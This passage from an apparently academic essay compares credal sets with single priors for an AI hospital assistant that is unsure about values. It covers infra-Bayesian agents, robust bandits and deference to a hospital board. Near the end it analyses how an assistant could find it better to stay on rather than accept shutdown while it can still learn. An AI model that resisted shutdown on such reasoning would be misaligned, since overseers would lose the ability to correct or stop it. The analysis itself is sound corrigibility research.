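The hospital assistant meets this condition with the trustworthy question about the distant future. It does nothing by default and, once informed, switches to restriction only after an "A". Before the answer is known, this arrangement has an expected value of 0.8 × 6(1 − q) − 0.2 × 9q = 4.8 − 6.6q. This lies between 0.84 and 4.14 across the range of q, so the arrangement beats doing nothing under every distribution.

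The result does not restore Good's theorem, as Molinari acknowledges. In White's puzzle, the informed self has no definite preference about the bet and leaves the default in place, so an agent can trust that self and still pay not to look. The proof also doesn't show that a machine should trust people. Molinari later argues that an agent should defer to someone else when it considers that person's beliefs a better basis for decisions. A machine would still have to work out whether the hospital board's beliefs meet that condition.

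Molinari's Strong Total Trust principle allows deference to experts who doubt themselves. Suppose three scientists each assign 80 per cent probability to a different one of three possibilities and 10 per cent to each of the others. Learning which scientist is the most accurate would tell you which possibility is true, so you would be more certain than that scientist. A stricter principle that requires you to copy the expert's beliefs exactly would therefore rule out deferring to "the most accurate scientist in the room". Allowing such deference matters if the best-informed people about the far future are also unsure of their own judgement.

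### Systems that learn with sets

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a maximin learning agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses do not include a complete description of the world. The agent's update rule addresses the problem of sticking to a plan. When an observation rules out some courses of events, the agent records the value it would have obtained in them. In White's puzzle, an agent that has seen "A" would still count what its plan would have earned after "not A". The total is $5 under every distribution, so it takes the bet.

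One test had two slot machines, called arms. The chance of winning could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if arm 1 kept winning more often, because an adversary could lower arm 1's chance of winning once the agent switched. This belief inertia is intentional, and it is sensible only if such an adversary is a real possibility.

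In another test, one arm paid off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the better arm could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table each had a single prior and always chose the arm with the highest expected value.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
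|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The credal set protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds that agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The tests are weak evidence that caution requires a credal set, because they did not include a Bayesian agent with an even prior, which would probably also have been cautious given how large the possible loss was.

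Kosoy and Pathak ask whether a computer can learn efficiently in a similar setting, the robust bandit. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set of outcome distributions. In each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to it. The learner's regret is its shortfall from the best payoff that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. For a class of problems with linear constraints, Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has total regret of about √T after T rounds, so playing a hundred times as long increases total regret about tenfold. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

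Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build credal sets from data by keeping every distribution that explains nearby training examples almost as well as the best one. In their driving task, a short route is better on average but crashes in about 27 per cent of drives. When it had few observations of the hazard, a cautious agent that relied on its best estimate took this route, because it had recorded no crashes and so estimated the risk as zero. An equally cautious agent with a credal set never crashed. This method would not narrow the range of probabilities for H3, because H1 and H3 explain people's answers equally well, so it would keep every division of probability between them.

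In all of these systems, the designer supplies the reward or loss function, and the sets represent uncertainty about the world. It would be easy to write down a version in which the reward function is also unknown, but maximin would then depend on the arbitrary constants described above. Benavoli and colleagues come closest to representing imprecision about values, but their machine uses a set of utility functions to represent conflicts between a person's values, and an ordinary probability distribution over what those functions are. Lazzati and Metelli's robust reward learner also uses a set of reward functions, but assigns them no probabilities.

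### Questions and deference

Questions about present-day patients don't help the assistant decide about the drug, whether it has a single prior or a credal set. The credal set makes it easier to see that the answers aren't helping, because its range of probabilities stays at 0.1 to 0.6 as they accumulate.

Questions about the distant future are different. Under maximin, the assistant would do nothing if it had to choose now, which has a value of 0. If it plans to ask and restrict the drug only after an "A", its lower expectation rises to 0.84, so it should ask if asking lowers the payoff by less than 0.84. With a single prior of one-third for H3, the same answer was worth 1.6. Both figures assume that people's answers reflect their values.

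The effect on deference depends on what the overseers know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their robot a single distribution over the value of its action. With a range instead, the assistant's options have these expected values:

| Option | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the drug at once | 4.5 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it to a board that is right nine times in ten | 4.8 | 1.6 |
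| Leave it to a board that tosses a coin | 2.3 | −1.5 |

The reliable board is the best choice under every distribution in the range, so all the rules recommend deferring to it. A set of probabilities can also reduce the influence of one overconfident prior. An assistant that gave H3 a probability of only 2 per cent acted without consulting this board. If the set runs from 2 per cent to one-third, maximin and minimax regret both recommend deferring. This partly answers Neth's objection that deference depends on the designer's prior, though the designer still has to choose the range and estimate how reliable the board is.

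A credal set also affects the argument about fully updated deference, which assumes that a machine with nothing left to learn will average over the remaining hypotheses and act. With a set, there is no single average. Under E-admissibility or maximality, both policies for the drug remain permissible, and a designer could add a rule that people choose whenever more than one policy is permissible. The rule would apply permanently because the range of probabilities never narrows. But the assistant would defer because of the rule, not because of its uncertainty, since nothing in the table gives it a reason of its own to prefer a board that tosses a coin. The rule also would not make the assistant accept a shutdown while it can still learn. Staying on to find out which hypothesis is right was better than obeying the board under both H1 and H3, so it is better under every distribution over them.

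### The case for a single prior

A Bayesian who prefers single priors can represent the same doubt with a hierarchical prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of q. If all values from 0.1 to 0.6 are equally likely, their average is 0.35, and restriction is worth 6 − 15 × 0.35 = 0.75, so the assistant should restrict the drug. It would make the same choices with a simple prior of 0.35 for H3, including choices about which questions to ask. It would never give anything up to avoid free information, and it would always reach a decision.

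Lim points out that when all the priors in a set predict the same data, updating leaves a distribution over those priors unchanged. A supporter of credal sets would conclude that the extra layer is as arbitrary as the single prior it was meant to improve. But a credal set replaces one arbitrary number with two, its lower and upper limits, and no answer can correct those either. If the designer had capped q at 0.39, every rule would recommend restriction, whereas a cap of 0.41 leaves the matter open under E-admissibility and maximality.

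In a single decision, any choice that E-admissibility allows is also the best choice under some single prior, so a credal set doesn't help the hospital find a policy that no Bayesian would choose. It does show when the recommendation depends on a number that nobody has evidence for. A Bayesian could find this out by repeating the calculation with several reasonable priors, which amounts to using a credal set for the report and a single prior for the action. The assistant would then use one prior for H2 against the other two, which people's answers can correct, and state a range for H3. If the range includes 0.4, the hospital board should see it before anyone restricts the drug.
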